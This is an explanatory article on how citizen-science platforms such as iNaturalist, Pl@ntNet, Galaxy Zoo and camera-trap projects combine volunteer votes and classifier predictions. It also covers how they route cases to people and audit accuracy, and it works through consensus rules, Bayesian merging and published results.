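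Observers can also reject the Community Taxon, on one record or on all of theirs. The record then keeps the observer's identification and can become Research Grade only if the community later agrees with it. This protects experts outvoted by beginners, but also beginners who are wrong. A participant in the thread on initial IDs describes a record that four people identified correctly, while the observer, who had opted out, and one other person got it wrong. The correct name needed more than two-thirds of the identifications and had exactly two-thirds, so the record stayed on the wrong species' map.

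On 2 October 2025, iNaturalist started requiring the Observation Taxon and the Community Taxon to match before a record can be Research Grade. Previously, a record could be Research Grade under a subspecies that only the first person had named, if the second person named just the species. iNaturalist described this as a bug, since Research Grade was always meant to require community support for the displayed name. Staff noted in *Research Grade with only one ID at that rank* that the change wasn't retroactive, so old records keep their status until someone adds to or edits them.

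The fix means that a record can now wait in "Needs ID" even though everyone agrees on the species, because one person named a subspecies first. When taxonomists moved the hairy woodpecker to another genus, the site transferred the subspecies identifications before the others, so they became the first identifications on many records. One reviewer complained that nobody could be expected to go back and re-enter them all. Staff replied that the confusing cases affected only about 20,000 records out of hundreds of millions, and that they were trying to improve the system without a full overhaul. In January 2026, iNaturalist released a demo of another way to handle subspecies and asked users to vote on it.

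### Half a million unresolved disputes

Far more records are stuck because of ordinary disagreements. The user-built project Pre-Maverick collects records on which at least two people disagree with one, as pfau_tarleton explains in *Pre mavericks* (2023). ("Maverick" is the site's term for an identification that the consensus has overruled.) The project contains over half a million records, or roughly one in 600 on the site, though some are junk. Settling a record takes one more identification if the majority is right and usually four if the lone identifier is right, so clearing half a million would take roughly half a million to two million identifications.

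The project is partly an attempt to let identifiers reconsider before others have to outvote them. In *UPDATE 28 July cleared Pre-Mavericks for South Africa*, dianastuder writes that she wanted to find the records where she alone was holding back a consensus, before somebody had to add a third vote to overrule her.

Critics of the rule object most to the sequence wrong, right, right. The correct name then has exactly two-thirds of the votes, which isn't enough, because the threshold is also meant to stop two wrong votes from overriding a right one. One user guesses that the first identification is wrong perhaps 50 times as often as several later ones are. Another suggests giving first votes a weight of 0.9999 and later votes 1.001, just enough for the correct name to pass the threshold. Neither offers data. Others reply that right, wrong, wrong happens too, including one who admits to having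 cast one of the wrong votes, and that a record can wait for another vote if it needs one.

The order of votes is also hard to use in practice, because it doesn't always show who voted first. When taxonomists rename or split a species, the site replaces the affected identifications and puts the new ones at the end of the list. Weighting votes by skill would also break ties, and users asked for it as early as 2014. Ueda left it out of the new rule and said that any reputation system would have to be earned.

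Loarie defended the rule's caution in the 2014 discussion. With a given number of identifications, the site can file records under broad names and make fewer errors, or under precise names and make more. Without new information, he preferred the broad names. He thought the best solution was to get one more person who knew the species to look at the record. Filing a record under a broad name can make that harder, because specialists search for the groups they know, and someone searching for bulbuls won't find one filed under "birds".

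## Should better reviewers, or the model itself, carry more weight?

Unlike iNaturalist, Pl@ntNet gives more weight to the votes of people who have already identified many species correctly.

### How users earn weight on Pl@ntNet

Nobody marks the users' answers, so Pl@ntNet's software has to estimate from the same votes which names are right and which users are reliable. It does this in a loop, which Lefort and colleagues set out step by step:

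1. Every user starts with a weight of 0.74.
2. For each observation, the software adds up the weights behind each proposed species and picks the species with the highest total.
3. It marks the observation as valid if that total is at least 2 and makes up at least 70% of all the weight on the observation.
4. It counts how many different species each user has named correctly, going by the current labels. A species on the user's own valid observations counts as one. A species that the user has named only on other people's observations counts as a tenth, because someone who stood next to the plant had more to go on.
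5. It converts each user's count into a new weight and returns to step 2, until the results stop changing.

For a user with credit for n species, the weight is

w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

The last number is the natural logarithm of 2.1. (The slides for Lefort's *Cooperative data enrichment algorithms* print it as log(1.7), which would be 0.53.) The formula gives these weights:

| Species credited | Weight |
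|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 8.23 |
| 1,000 | 28.4 |

In the first round, three newcomers must agree before an observation becomes valid, since two have a combined weight of only 1.48. Two users are enough once each has credit for two species. A user credited with eight species can validate an observation alone. Lefort and colleagues call such users "self-validating".

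Suppose two newcomers identify a plant as a common species, and a botanist with credit for 100 species identifies it as a rarer relative. On Pl@ntNet, the botanist's name has 85% of the weight, so the observation becomes valid under that name. It would take five newcomers to make the botanist's name invalid and 12 to replace it. On iNaturalist, the original three votes would leave the record at a broader group.

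The count goes up when a user gets a new species right but doesn't go down when the user gets one wrong, so a user with eight correct species has the same weight after 80 mistakes as after none. The weight is also the same for every group of plants, so a botanist who knows 100 tree species has a weight of 8.23 even when voting on a sedge.

The loop can also let users raise their own weight. Once a user is self-validating, each new species they identify in their own photographs is valid until somebody objects, and adds to their weight. Under the rule as published, a user could go from eight species to 100 without anyone else looking at the 92 new ones. This matters because most observations on the platform have only one vote.

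Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) report in *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* that the platform still uses this kind of trust rating, now on 30 million shared observations. Some of the credit users earn may belong to the model. A beginner who accepts its suggestions for eight common plants, and gets other people to confirm them, can then validate their own observations without having recognised any of the eight.

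### Why not score people by how often they agree?

Lefort and colleagues rejected a more obvious measure of skill, how often a user agrees with the majority, because many species are rarely observed and botanical experts would get less weight than the average user.

Suppose an orchid specialist votes on 100 records of a rare orchid, and two beginners have already entered the name of a common relative on 60 of them. She disagrees with the majority on those 60, so her agreement score is 0.40. A beginner who votes only on dandelions and daisies might score 0.95. Two such beginners would have a combined weight of 1.90 against her 0.40, and the software would count her corrections as evidence that she is unreliable. If her weight depends on a count of species instead, the 60 disagreements don't lower it.

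Agreement with the majority is also a poor measure of a reviewer's skill when votes are scarce. A user who casts the only vote on each of their photographs always matches the majority, and so gets a perfect score.

### The test against three other rules

Lefort and colleagues compared Pl@ntNet's rule with a simple majority vote, weighting by agreement, and a version of iNaturalist's two-thirds rule. They tested the rules on the 26,811 observations that their expert botanists had named. They also counted how many of the experts' species each rule recovered in the ambiguous cases, since any species a rule fails to recover also drops out of the training data.

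| Rule | Accuracy on all expert-labelled observations | Experts' species recovered in ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 97% | 71% |
| Weighting by agreement | 98% | 73% |
| Two-thirds rule | 60% | 41% |
| Pl@ntNet's rule | 99% | almost 90% |

The two-thirds rule scores poorly here, mainly because every observation it left undecided counted as an error. The rule needs two votes, and only 17,125 of the observations had at least two, so it could not have scored above 64%. Its score of 60% means it was right on about 94% of the observations it could have decided. When it accepted a name on a disputed observation, it was right more often than majority vote or agreement weighting, but less often than Pl@ntNet's rule.

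On the full set of 6.7 million observations, the two-thirds rule would have kept only 23%. That would be a serious loss for Pl@ntNet, but it is weaker evidence about iNaturalist, where users know that a record needs a second vote and many reviewers look for records that need one. The tested version also could not fall back to a genus when people disagreed about the species.

The other three rules are harder to compare than the table suggests, because the experts' votes were both the answer key and part of the voting. Majority vote was bound to be right whenever nobody disagreed with the expert. The comparison therefore depends on the observations where users disagreed, and there were only 1,263. The overall percentages imply that majority vote got more than half of those 1,263 wrong, while Pl@ntNet's rule got at least two-thirds right.

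So counting species seems to identify the expert botanists without anyone supplying a list. The test can't show what happens when a prolific user is wrong and no expert has checked, which is where self-validation is riskiest.

### Giving the model a vote

The rule that Lefort and colleagues evaluated gives the model no vote of its own. They also tested four ways of adding one:

| Variant | How the model votes | Can it validate a name alone? | Result |
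|---|---|---|---|
| AI as user | It earns weight by the same formula as people | Yes, once it has credit for eight species | Its weight overpowers the people's |
| Fixed weight | It votes on everything with a weight of 1.7 | No | Worse than the confident variant |
| Invalidating | Its weight of 1.7 can only help to reject a name | No | It removes doubtful records but can't correct a wrong name |
| Confident | It votes with a weight of 1.7 when its confidence is above a threshold | No | Best overall, with a threshold of 0.7 |

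The first variant fails because a classifier can name far more species than any person. A model that matched the accepted names of 10,000 species, all on other people's photographs, would get credit for 1,000 species and a weight of about 28. That is more than the combined weight of three botanists credited with 100 species each. The next model would learn mostly from the previous model's predictions, which Lefort and colleagues call a dangerous feedback loop.

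The model's fixed weight is below 2 so that it can't validate its own answers. The weight is also meant to let the model block two users who agree on a wrong name when both are just short of self-validating. Two such users have a combined weight of 3.9. If the model votes against them with its weight of 1.7, their share falls to 3.9 out of 5.6, just under the required 70%. By the same arithmetic, the model can block any lone user with credit for fewer than 27 species. A botanist with credit for 100 species would keep 83% of the weight, so the name would stay valid.

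The ban on self-validation still lets the model validate an observation with one newcomer's agreement, since their weights, 1.7 and 0.74, add up to 2.44. If the newcomer simply accepted the name the app suggested, the observation becomes valid on the model's opinion alone, counted twice. This can't happen in the invalidating variant, because the model's agreement adds no weight.

Lefort and colleagues found that the model was underconfident on the expert-labelled observations as a whole. But where users disagreed, it was overconfident in its most confident predictions, which made up about half of those cases. A confidence threshold lets these predictions through, in the cases where an extra vote is most likely to change the outcome. The researchers therefore advise recalibrating the model before using the confident variant, even though that variant performed best.

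### Multiplying odds instead of adding votes

A vote with a weight of 1.7 counts the same whether the model is naming a dandelion, which it rarely gets wrong, or a sedge, which it often misidentifies. Bayesian merging accounts for the difference because it calculates how likely each answer would be if a given species were correct.

The method uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1/19. Let H be the hypothesis that a photograph shows a particular species, and E an answer that someone gives. Bayes' rule says

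P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given that answer. The same rule holds for "not H". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves

odds after the answer = odds before it × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more often this answer turns up when H is true than when it is false. With two independent answers, we multiply twice:

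final odds = prior odds × ratio of the first answer × ratio of the second answer

Suppose 5% of the bumblebee photographs on a site show the heath bumblebee. A reviewer labels one photograph "heath". If reviewers use that label for 60% of real heath bumblebees and 5% of other bees, the likelihood ratio is 12. The model labels the same photograph "garden bumblebee", a similar species. If it uses that label for 10% of heath bumblebees and 20% of other bees, the ratio for "heath" is 0.5. The final odds are 1/19 × 12 × 0.5 = 6/19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24%. With the reviewer's label alone, the probability would have been 39%.

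The software repeats this for every species and picks the one with the highest odds. It can also use a wrong answer as evidence, which no system of adding votes can do. If the model labeled 40% of heath bumblebees "garden" but only 20% of other bees, that answer would double the odds that the bee was a heath bumblebee.

Siddharthan, Lambin and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Without a Crowd*, used this method to combine volunteers' answers on BeeWatch, a British bumblebee recording site. They took the likelihood ratios from a table of how often volunteers gave each answer for each species, as identified by experts. They added one to every cell because a single zero would rule out a species whatever later volunteers said. SWAP, a method used with Galaxy Zoo, also updates a probability after each volunteer's answer.

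A single volunteer was right 59% of the time. The Bayesian method collected answers for each photograph until one species reached odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. On 387 photographs, it was right 91% of the time when it used separate ratios for each volunteer, and it needed an average of 3.2 answers per photograph. With one set of ratios for everybody, it was right 88% of the time and needed 2.6 answers. Majority vote was also right 88% of the time, but it used all the answers, nearly 11 per photograph.

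The Bayesian method did less well on rare bees. Majority vote correctly identified both photographs of the red-tailed cuckoo bumblebee, while neither Bayesian version identified either one. Two photographs are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense because a rare species starts with low odds and the table contains few examples from which to estimate its ratios. Pl@ntNet's method, by contrast, doesn't give common species higher starting odds.

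Pl@ntNet couldn't easily adopt the full Bayesian method, which needs a separate table for each volunteer. A table of 22 true species against 22 answers has 484 cells, which is just about manageable. The dataset Lefort and colleagues used had 11,425 species and 823,251 users, so the tables would need about 100 trillion cells in total, with only nine million votes to fill them. The data can support a single number per user, though that is a crude measure.

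In their study of the bumblebee training tool, Sharma and colleagues used the same formula to merge one person's answer with one model's answer. The merged answer was right 66% of the time. The accuracies they report for each group of images imply that people's own final answers, in the version with suggestions, were right about 64% of the time, so merging probably added only about two percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the images for which one species had a probability above 50%, which was 91.8% of them, accuracy rose to 70.3%. These figures imply that the merged answer was right for only about a fifth of the dropped images, so the probabilities were a good way to identify images that the merged answer was likely to get wrong.

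### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula for two answers assumes that they are independent once we know the true species. In the bumblebee tool they weren't, because people saw the model's top three species before answering. The correct ratio for the second answer is

P(second answer | H, first answer) / P(second answer | not H, first answer)

and this can be far smaller than the ratio for someone who answers alone.

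Suppose that in the heath bumblebee example the model answers first and labels the photograph "heath", with a ratio of 8. That raises the probability from 5% to 30%. A reviewer then sees the name and clicks "Agree" without looking at the photograph. She would have clicked it whatever the picture showed, so the correct ratio for her answer is 1 and the probability should stay at 30%. If the software multiplies the odds by 12, as it would for an independent reviewer, the probability rises to 83%.

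Even a minority of such reviewers makes agreement with the model much weaker evidence. Suppose 30% agree without looking and the other 70% judge as independently as before. Reviewers then agree with the model on 72% of real heath bumblebees and 33.5% of the other bees that the model calls "heath". The ratio drops from 12 to about 2.1, and the probability that the bee is a heath bumblebee, given both answers, is 48%.

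In this example, only the reviewers who looked can disagree, so a rejection of "heath" still has a ratio of 0.42, the same as if everyone had looked. A system that shows people the model's answer first should therefore give much less weight to their agreement than to their disagreement.

The 66% in the bumblebee study is still a fair measure of accuracy, because Sharma and colleagues checked the merged answers against the experts' identifications. Double counting mainly distorts the odds, which may favor the right species but overstate how certain it is. This matters when someone uses the odds to decide which records need no further checking.

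Software can correct for this if it models how people influence one another. *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach on 30,000 iNaturalist records of 30 bird species. Its software estimated each reviewer's skill and how much each reviewer trusted the names already on the page. In one record, three people had called a bird a great egret before a fourth called it a snowy egret. iNaturalist's rule would keep "great egret", with 75% of the votes. Because the fourth person had a strong record on these species, the software correctly chose "snowy egret".

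Allowing for influence reduced the error rate by 59% in a version with one skill score per person, and by 85% in one that also tracked which species each person confused. The best version made 28 errors in the whole set, 90% fewer than majority vote, and some of those 28 were mistakes in the reference labels. The birds were well photographed and the error rate was already low, and the experiment covered only people's influence on each other. But the same approach could treat the model as the first reviewer on the page. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a related method that combines the answers of one person and one machine, and learns from data how strongly those answers are correlated.

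It is simpler to keep the answers separate in the first place. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and a model answer independently and a second person breaks the tie if they differ. If the person's accuracy is h, the model's is m and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the model is right. If people and the model are each right 80% of the time, the final decision is right about 90% of the time. But if people are right 60% of the time and the model 87%, it is right only 78% of the time, which is worse than the model alone. The answers are still independent, but when the first person and the model disagree, a second person who is less accurate than the model decides.

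## Which cases should go to people at all?

All of these rules need at least one person to look at every picture, and Galaxy Zoo used to ask about 40 people. Galaxy Zoo 2, one edition of the project, took 430 days to collect 14 million classifications of 285,962 galaxies. Many of those votes added little because the first few people had already agreed that the galaxy was smooth and round. The project has since tried to collect fewer votes on easy galaxies, first by stopping the voting earlier and then by using a model to classify some of them.

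### Stopping once the answer is clear

Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks*, replayed the Galaxy Zoo 2 votes through SWAP, which was originally written to search for gravitational lenses. They used only the first question, whether the galaxy is smooth or has features.

SWAP estimates how often each volunteer recognises a featured galaxy and how often she recognises a featureless one. Both estimates start at 50% and change as she classifies galaxies that professional astronomers have already labelled. Each new galaxy starts with a 50% probability of having features, and every vote multiplies the odds by that volunteer's likelihood ratio. SWAP retires the galaxy (stops collecting votes on it) once the probability rises above 99% or falls below 0.4%.

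The average volunteer in the replay recognised 63% of featured galaxies and 65% of featureless ones. A "featured" vote from such a volunteer has a likelihood ratio of 0.63/0.35, or 1.8, so it takes eight of these votes in a row to retire a galaxy as featured. If volunteers are right 95% of the time on both kinds, the ratio is 19 and two votes are enough. Opposing votes cancel out, so ambiguous galaxies keep collecting votes.

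SWAP retired 226,124 galaxies using the votes from the project's first 92 days. The original method would have retired about 48,000, so SWAP was nearly five times faster, and its labels agreed with the original ones 95.7% of the time. The median galaxy needed nine votes, compared with 30 in a simulation that treated all volunteers as equally skilled.

Not all of the other 4.3% are mistakes. The original label was only the majority's answer, and most of the disagreements were over galaxies that had split the volunteers almost evenly. The comparison is also a little unfair to the original project, which needed many votes partly so that enough people would reach the later questions. But Beck and colleagues found that even for the first question alone, collecting a fixed number of votes per galaxy would have taken 3.5 times as many votes to reach about the same accuracy.

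### Letting a model retire galaxies

The researchers then added a random forest, a classifier that averages the answers of many simple decision trees, and called the combined system Galaxy Zoo Express. The classifier used five measurements of each galaxy's shape, such as how concentrated the light is, and learned from the galaxies that SWAP had already retired. By day 12 of the replay its accuracy had levelled off, and the system started using it on the remaining galaxies. The classifier immediately retired more than 70,000 of them, each with an estimated probability of having features of at least 90% or at most 10%.

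After 32 days, people and the model together had retired 210,803 galaxies using fewer than a million votes. Their labels agreed with the originals 93.1% of the time, only 2.6 points less than with SWAP alone. But the combined system recognised 94% of featured galaxies, down from 99% with SWAP alone. Judging by the published percentages, it labelled about 3,500 featured galaxies as featureless, compared with about 600 for SWAP alone.

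Some of the model's apparent errors were actually the volunteers' mistakes. In 7,060 cases the model confidently answered "featured" when most volunteers had said otherwise. Beck and colleagues inspected several hundred of these and judged that most did have features. Many were discs without spiral arms or strong bars, which volunteers had called smooth. The researchers recommended that people review a portion of the galaxies the model retires, and that an expert check the ones with strong disagreement. Their inspection covered galaxies the model had called featured, so we can learn little from it about featured galaxies that the system classified as not featured.

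### Choosing the galaxies that teach the model most

*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021) covers 314,000 galaxies. Collecting 40 volunteer votes on each would have taken about eight years. Instead, about 140,000 galaxies received at least 30 votes and the rest received about five. A neural network trained on these votes then classified all 314,000 galaxies.

Like Zoobot, the network predicts how volunteers' votes will split, so a prediction of 50% "featured" can mean two things. The galaxy may be so blurred that volunteers would split evenly, in which case more votes on it would barely improve the network. Or the network may not have learned to classify galaxies like this one, in which case more votes would help a lot.

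To tell these apart, the team ran the network several times with different parts randomly switched off, and looked for galaxies on which the resulting versions confidently disagreed. The measure is called mutual information:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a single yes-or-no vote, it is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If every version predicts 50%, both terms are 1 and I is 0. If half the versions predict 95% and half predict 5%, the average is still 50% and the first term is still 1. But each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.29, so I is 0.71. The second galaxy is the one to show to volunteers. (The project did this calculation for the number of "featured" votes among many volunteers.)

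This approach is called active learning. From June 2019, the system repeatedly scored a random batch of 32,768 galaxies, sent the top 1,000 to volunteers for about 40 votes each, and retrained the network on the results. *Probabilistic Morphology through Bayesian CNNs and Active Learning* (Walmsley, Smith and colleagues, 2019) found in an earlier simulation that choosing galaxies this way required up to 35–60% fewer labelled galaxies, depending on the feature.

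The live project is weaker evidence, because active learning chose only 6,939 of the 140,000 galaxies. Walmsley and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear measurement of whether active learning improved the network. It also made the sample less representative. The chosen galaxies had features far more often than the others, so anyone who needs a random sample has to leave out the chosen ones.

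Where volunteers largely agreed, the final network matched them about 99% of the time, and its predictions were about as close to the crowd's answer as the votes of 5 to 15 people.

But the galaxies most useful for training a network aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. If every version of the network gives the same wrong answer with 98% confidence, I is zero and the galaxy goes to the bottom of the list. The galaxies at the top were often so unusual that the team doubted the network could learn from them. This is one reason the team ranked random batches rather than the whole set. An astronomer looking for new kinds of object might want people to see those unusual galaxies.

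### What volunteers found among the plain galaxies

After people had fully classified the first 16,671 images in the Cosmic Dawn project, Pearson and colleagues let Zoobot withdraw plain galaxies from the next 30,676 images. Zoobot withdrew an image if it predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than 20% of volunteers would choose "features or disk". Every week the team retrained Zoobot on the new votes and ran it again.

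The rule retired 77.8% of the images in the second batch early, after a median of four votes, and it retired 528 images before any volunteer had seen them. Images across the whole batch averaged 14 votes instead of 40, which made classification about 2.9 times faster, less than the factor of five that initial tests had suggested.

The rule used only the first question, and Zoobot made no predictions about rare features such as gravitational lenses. A lens can look like a smooth, plain galaxy with a faint arc beside it. Near the end of the project, the team therefore showed volunteers 22,587 images that people hadn't fully classified, mostly ones retired early. The volunteers used a phone app that asked only whether the image contained a lens.

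Across the project, volunteers found 57 objects that experts accepted as lenses or possible lenses, and 51 of them were new. Volunteers found 23 through the phone app, including 21 that no other method found. They found 34 by tagging images on the discussion boards, outside the regular questions, including 11 that no other method found. They found 23 through the regular questions, only two of them found by no other method. Experts gave 27 of the 57 their lowest grade, so some may turn out not to be lenses.

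Nobody had trained Zoobot to look for lenses, so it would be too simple to say that it missed 21 of them. The early retirements also conflicted with the rule that an image needed at least six votes for "lens or arc" to count as a candidate from the regular questions. At least half of the images retired early had four votes or fewer, so they couldn't have qualified even if every volunteer had seen the arc.

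People weren't good at spotting everything they were asked to find. Volunteers tagged thousands of galaxies as unusually red, but many of these were closer to orange. Pearson and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might do better.

### Common animals and rare ones

Camera traps are motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. They photograph a few common species thousands of times and most others rarely, so a classifier has very uneven training data.

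*Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024) describes a project that uses the model's answer to decide how many human votes an image needs. If the model labels an image as wildebeest, zebra or impala with 80% confidence and the first five volunteers agree, the label stands. For most other species, a label needs at least half of ten votes or a quarter of 15, and the research team reviews images that still have no clear winner. Before the project used a model, up to 20 people looked at each image. Adding the model halved the classification time for the Serengeti.

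The researchers compared both methods with experts' labels on 5,314 records of 44 species:

| Species | Errors by the model alone | Errors with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Plains zebra | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| Wildebeest | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Thomson's gazelle | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Leopard | 35.5% | 4.3% |
| Aardwolf | 37.2% | 44.6% |
| Caracal | 82.8% | 3.4% |
| Steenbok | 100% | 48.6% |
| All 44 species | 34.9% | 8.7% |

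The overall error rate of 34.9% is high partly because the researchers included every available record of the rare species. On a test set with the usual mix of animals, the model was wrong only 10.6% of the time, but that average is a poor guide to its error rate on caracals.

Rarity is only one factor in deciding which images should go to people. The model had very few training images of crested porcupines but got only about 5% of them wrong, presumably because nothing else there looks like a porcupine. People made the results worse for two species. Volunteers often called aardwolves striped hyenas, perhaps because they hoped to see one, and they confused Thomson's gazelles with similar antelopes. More votes from the same people won't fix a mistake that most of them make, so these images need an expert.

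*Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data* (Sharpe, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler rule on 4,849 image sequences from the British project MammalWeb. A label is accepted if the human and the model agree, and other sequences need further review. The model alone was right 78% of the time. The human answers came from registered users and from visitors to a Newcastle museum, who could classify images on public screens without an account.

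| Human answer | Accuracy alone | Sequences where the model agreed | Accuracy when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First registered user | 95% | 3,676 | 96% |
| Registered users' consensus | 97% | 3,321 | 97% |
| Museum visitors' consensus | 71% | 1,713 | 98% |

The model's agreement added almost nothing to the accuracy of registered users' answers. Judging by the figures, when the model disagreed with the first registered user, the user was still right about nine times out of ten, so most of the cases sent for further review already had the correct answer. Agreement improved accuracy much more for museum visitors, because although they and the model both made many mistakes, they seldom chose the same wrong animal. But nearly two-thirds of the sequences remained unsettled, and Sharpe and colleagues suggest passing those to registered users.

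All three rules were less reliable when people and models both answered "nothing", because both can miss an animal that is blurred or half out of the frame.

### The errors that nobody sees

*Modeling with the Crowd* (Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues, 2019) argues that it is neither rational nor ethical to use volunteers' time on images that a model can already classify accurately. That is hard to dispute, but it requires knowing which images those are. Routing by confidence sends people only the cases where the model is unsure, so they never see its confident errors.

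In tests by Huebner and colleagues, the classifier had at least 95% confidence in 69.5% of 36,469 records, and it was right on 97.2% of those. If the project had accepted all of these answers and sent people only the rest, people would have received 30% of the records and about 82% of the errors, which is an efficient use of their time. But about 700 errors, or 18% of the total, would have entered the data unreviewed.

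Better volunteers or a better aggregation rule can't correct errors in cases that people never see. Retraining doesn't help much either, since the new training data contain no human corrections for those cases. A rater who checks only the drug claims that a second model doubts would likewise miss any errors in the other claims.

The errors may also fall mostly on one group. The model got 24 of the 29 caracal records wrong, most often labeling them as lions. Suppose it labels 970 images "lion", of which 950 show lions and 20 show caracals. The label is then right about 98% of the time, and a project might reasonably decide to stop checking it. If the reserve's cameras took only 25 images of caracals, 20 of those would then stay in the data as lions.

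A rule that always sends rare species to people would miss these images, because it relies on the model's label, and the model labelled them "lion". In the real project, volunteers looked at every image with an animal in it, including these. Huebner and colleagues suggest that people may not need to see images of species for which the model has a low error rate. But their error rates measure how often the model mislabels images of a given species, such as zebras. People also need to know what else the model labels "zebra" before they stop checking images with that label.

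### Checking the confident cases

One remedy is to send people a random sample of cases, whatever the model's score. The Euclid telescope's lens searches do this. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025) reports that volunteers in the first search looked at 115,329 images, of which 78,214 had high scores from at least one model and the rest were random. Experts then graded the candidates. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (2025) reports that only two of the 250 best lenses and eight of the 247 in the next grade came from random images that no model had selected.

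The random images were only about 4% of roughly a million, so each lens found among them represents about 25 in the whole set. That implies the models missed about 50 lenses of the best grade, and about 250 of both grades together, compared with 487 that they helped to find. These estimates are rough. The best-grade estimate is based on only two lenses, so the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from six to 180.

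*Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration* (2026) describes the next search, which gave volunteers the 220,000 most promising of 68 million images and another 50,000 chosen at random. The team uses the random images to estimate how common detectable lenses are. These images make up almost a fifth of the volunteers' work but only one in 1,360 of all the images. A sample like this can measure how many lenses the models miss, but it recovers very few of them.

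A small sample may miss a problem entirely. If the Cosmic Dawn team had checked 1,000 random images instead of all 22,587 in the phone app, it would have expected to find about one of the 21 extra lenses and had a 39% chance of finding none.

Looking at everything again was practical because the question was so simple. The app retired an image after six unanimous "no" votes, or after ten votes otherwise, so the second look took between about 136,000 and 226,000 votes. That was roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 800,000 or so votes that early retirement had saved. It used a smaller share of the time saved, because each saved vote would have involved several questions.

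Another remedy is to lower the threshold for rare but important classes. If p is the model's probability that an image shows a lens, it is worth sending to a person when

p × cost of missing a lens > cost of one human check

If missing a gravitational lens is as bad as wasting 1,000 checks, people should see every image with more than a 0.1% chance of containing one, even though nearly all of them will show no lens. The threshold can be much higher for wildebeest, because one missed record hardly matters. This works only if the model's low probabilities are reliable. A model that gives a steenbok a probability of zero will miss it at any threshold, and no model can assign a probability to a species that isn't on its list.

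The MammalWeb rule handles unlisted species better than a confidence rule does. MammalWeb's model had no category for hares or stoats, so its label could never match a correct identification of one, and the sequence would go to further review. A confidence rule could have accepted the model's wrong label without that review. However, the MammalWeb rule requires at least one person to look at every sequence, which is feasible for 4,849 sequences but not for Euclid's 68 million images.

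Euclid's teams instead use several models, built by different groups and sensitive to different kinds of lens. In the first search, volunteers saw an image if any one model ranked it highly, so they could still see a lens that another model had confidently rejected. No model had ranked any of the ten lenses in the random images highly.

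## How do the platforms know how often the accepted answer is wrong?

Euclid's random images help astronomers estimate what the models miss. A platform can similarly check its accepted answers by having skilled people re-identify a sample of its pictures. The error rate they find depends on who they are and whether they can see the accepted answer. iNaturalist has run checks both with the answer visible and with it hidden.

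### The 2017 experiment with hidden names

Loarie (2017), in *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, compared two busy reviewers who had both identified the same 3,598 records and found only two conflicts. One of the reviewers, Jakob, replied that there had been at least ten, but most no longer showed because Jakob had since changed the identifications that were clearly wrong. The comparison therefore measured how well the two agreed after making corrections and couldn't show how often they had been wrong at first.

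Loarie then proposed a blind experiment in which experts with credentials from outside the site, such as museum and university taxonomists, would use a version of the identification page that hid everyone else's answers. The site stored the name each record had just before the expert answered, so that later corrections couldn't erase an error.

iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* (2017) gave results for the first 1,156 answers. In 88% of cases the expert's name matched the existing one or was more precise. In 8% it contradicted the existing name, and in 4% it was broader, which iNaturalist took to mean that the existing name was too precise. Once there were more than 3,000 answers, iNaturalist put the share of correct records at 92%. This isn't a figure for Research Grade, because the experts also saw records that were still waiting for a second opinion.

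Some of the remaining 8% were the experts' mistakes. The page also hid the observers' notes, so an expert couldn't always tell which plant in a picture was the subject. One expert named the laurel sumac when the observer had meant the California brittlebush. Another gave a species for a record that already had a subspecies, and the system counted this as a dispute although the expert had never seen the subspecies name. One participant thought they made more errors than usual without the notes on habitat and scent. iNaturalist asked the experts to skip such records, which probably also made the sample easier.

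The experiment produced a way to predict which records are correct. For each record, iNaturalist counted its identifiers' past successes, when they were the first to propose a name in that group that others later accepted, and their failures, when others overruled them. Its statistical model gave a record a 99% chance of being correct if the identifiers had 200 successes and no failures, and a 62% chance if they had ten of each. In 2024, iNaturalist used the same kind of success to choose its auditors.

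### Open audits from 2024

The newer audits, called Observation Accuracy Experiments, use random samples of records from the whole site. Volunteers called validators check the records. To qualify, a person must on at least three occasions have been the first to suggest a taxon that the community then accepted. In the first round, iNaturalist tried to find five validators for each record. They worked on the ordinary site, where they could see the existing names and one another's answers.

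A record counts as correct if the validators' name matches the existing one or is more precise. It counts as incorrect if their name is on another branch of the tree, or if they give a broader name and explicitly dispute the existing one. It counts as uncertain if they give a broader name without disputing the existing one, if they contradict each other, or if no qualified person answers.

| Round | Records sampled | Where validators had to have identified the taxon before | Research Grade records correct |
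|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| February 2024 | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| March 2024 | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| May 2024 | 10,000 | Same country, where possible | 95% |
| December 2025 | 10,000 | Same country | 91% |

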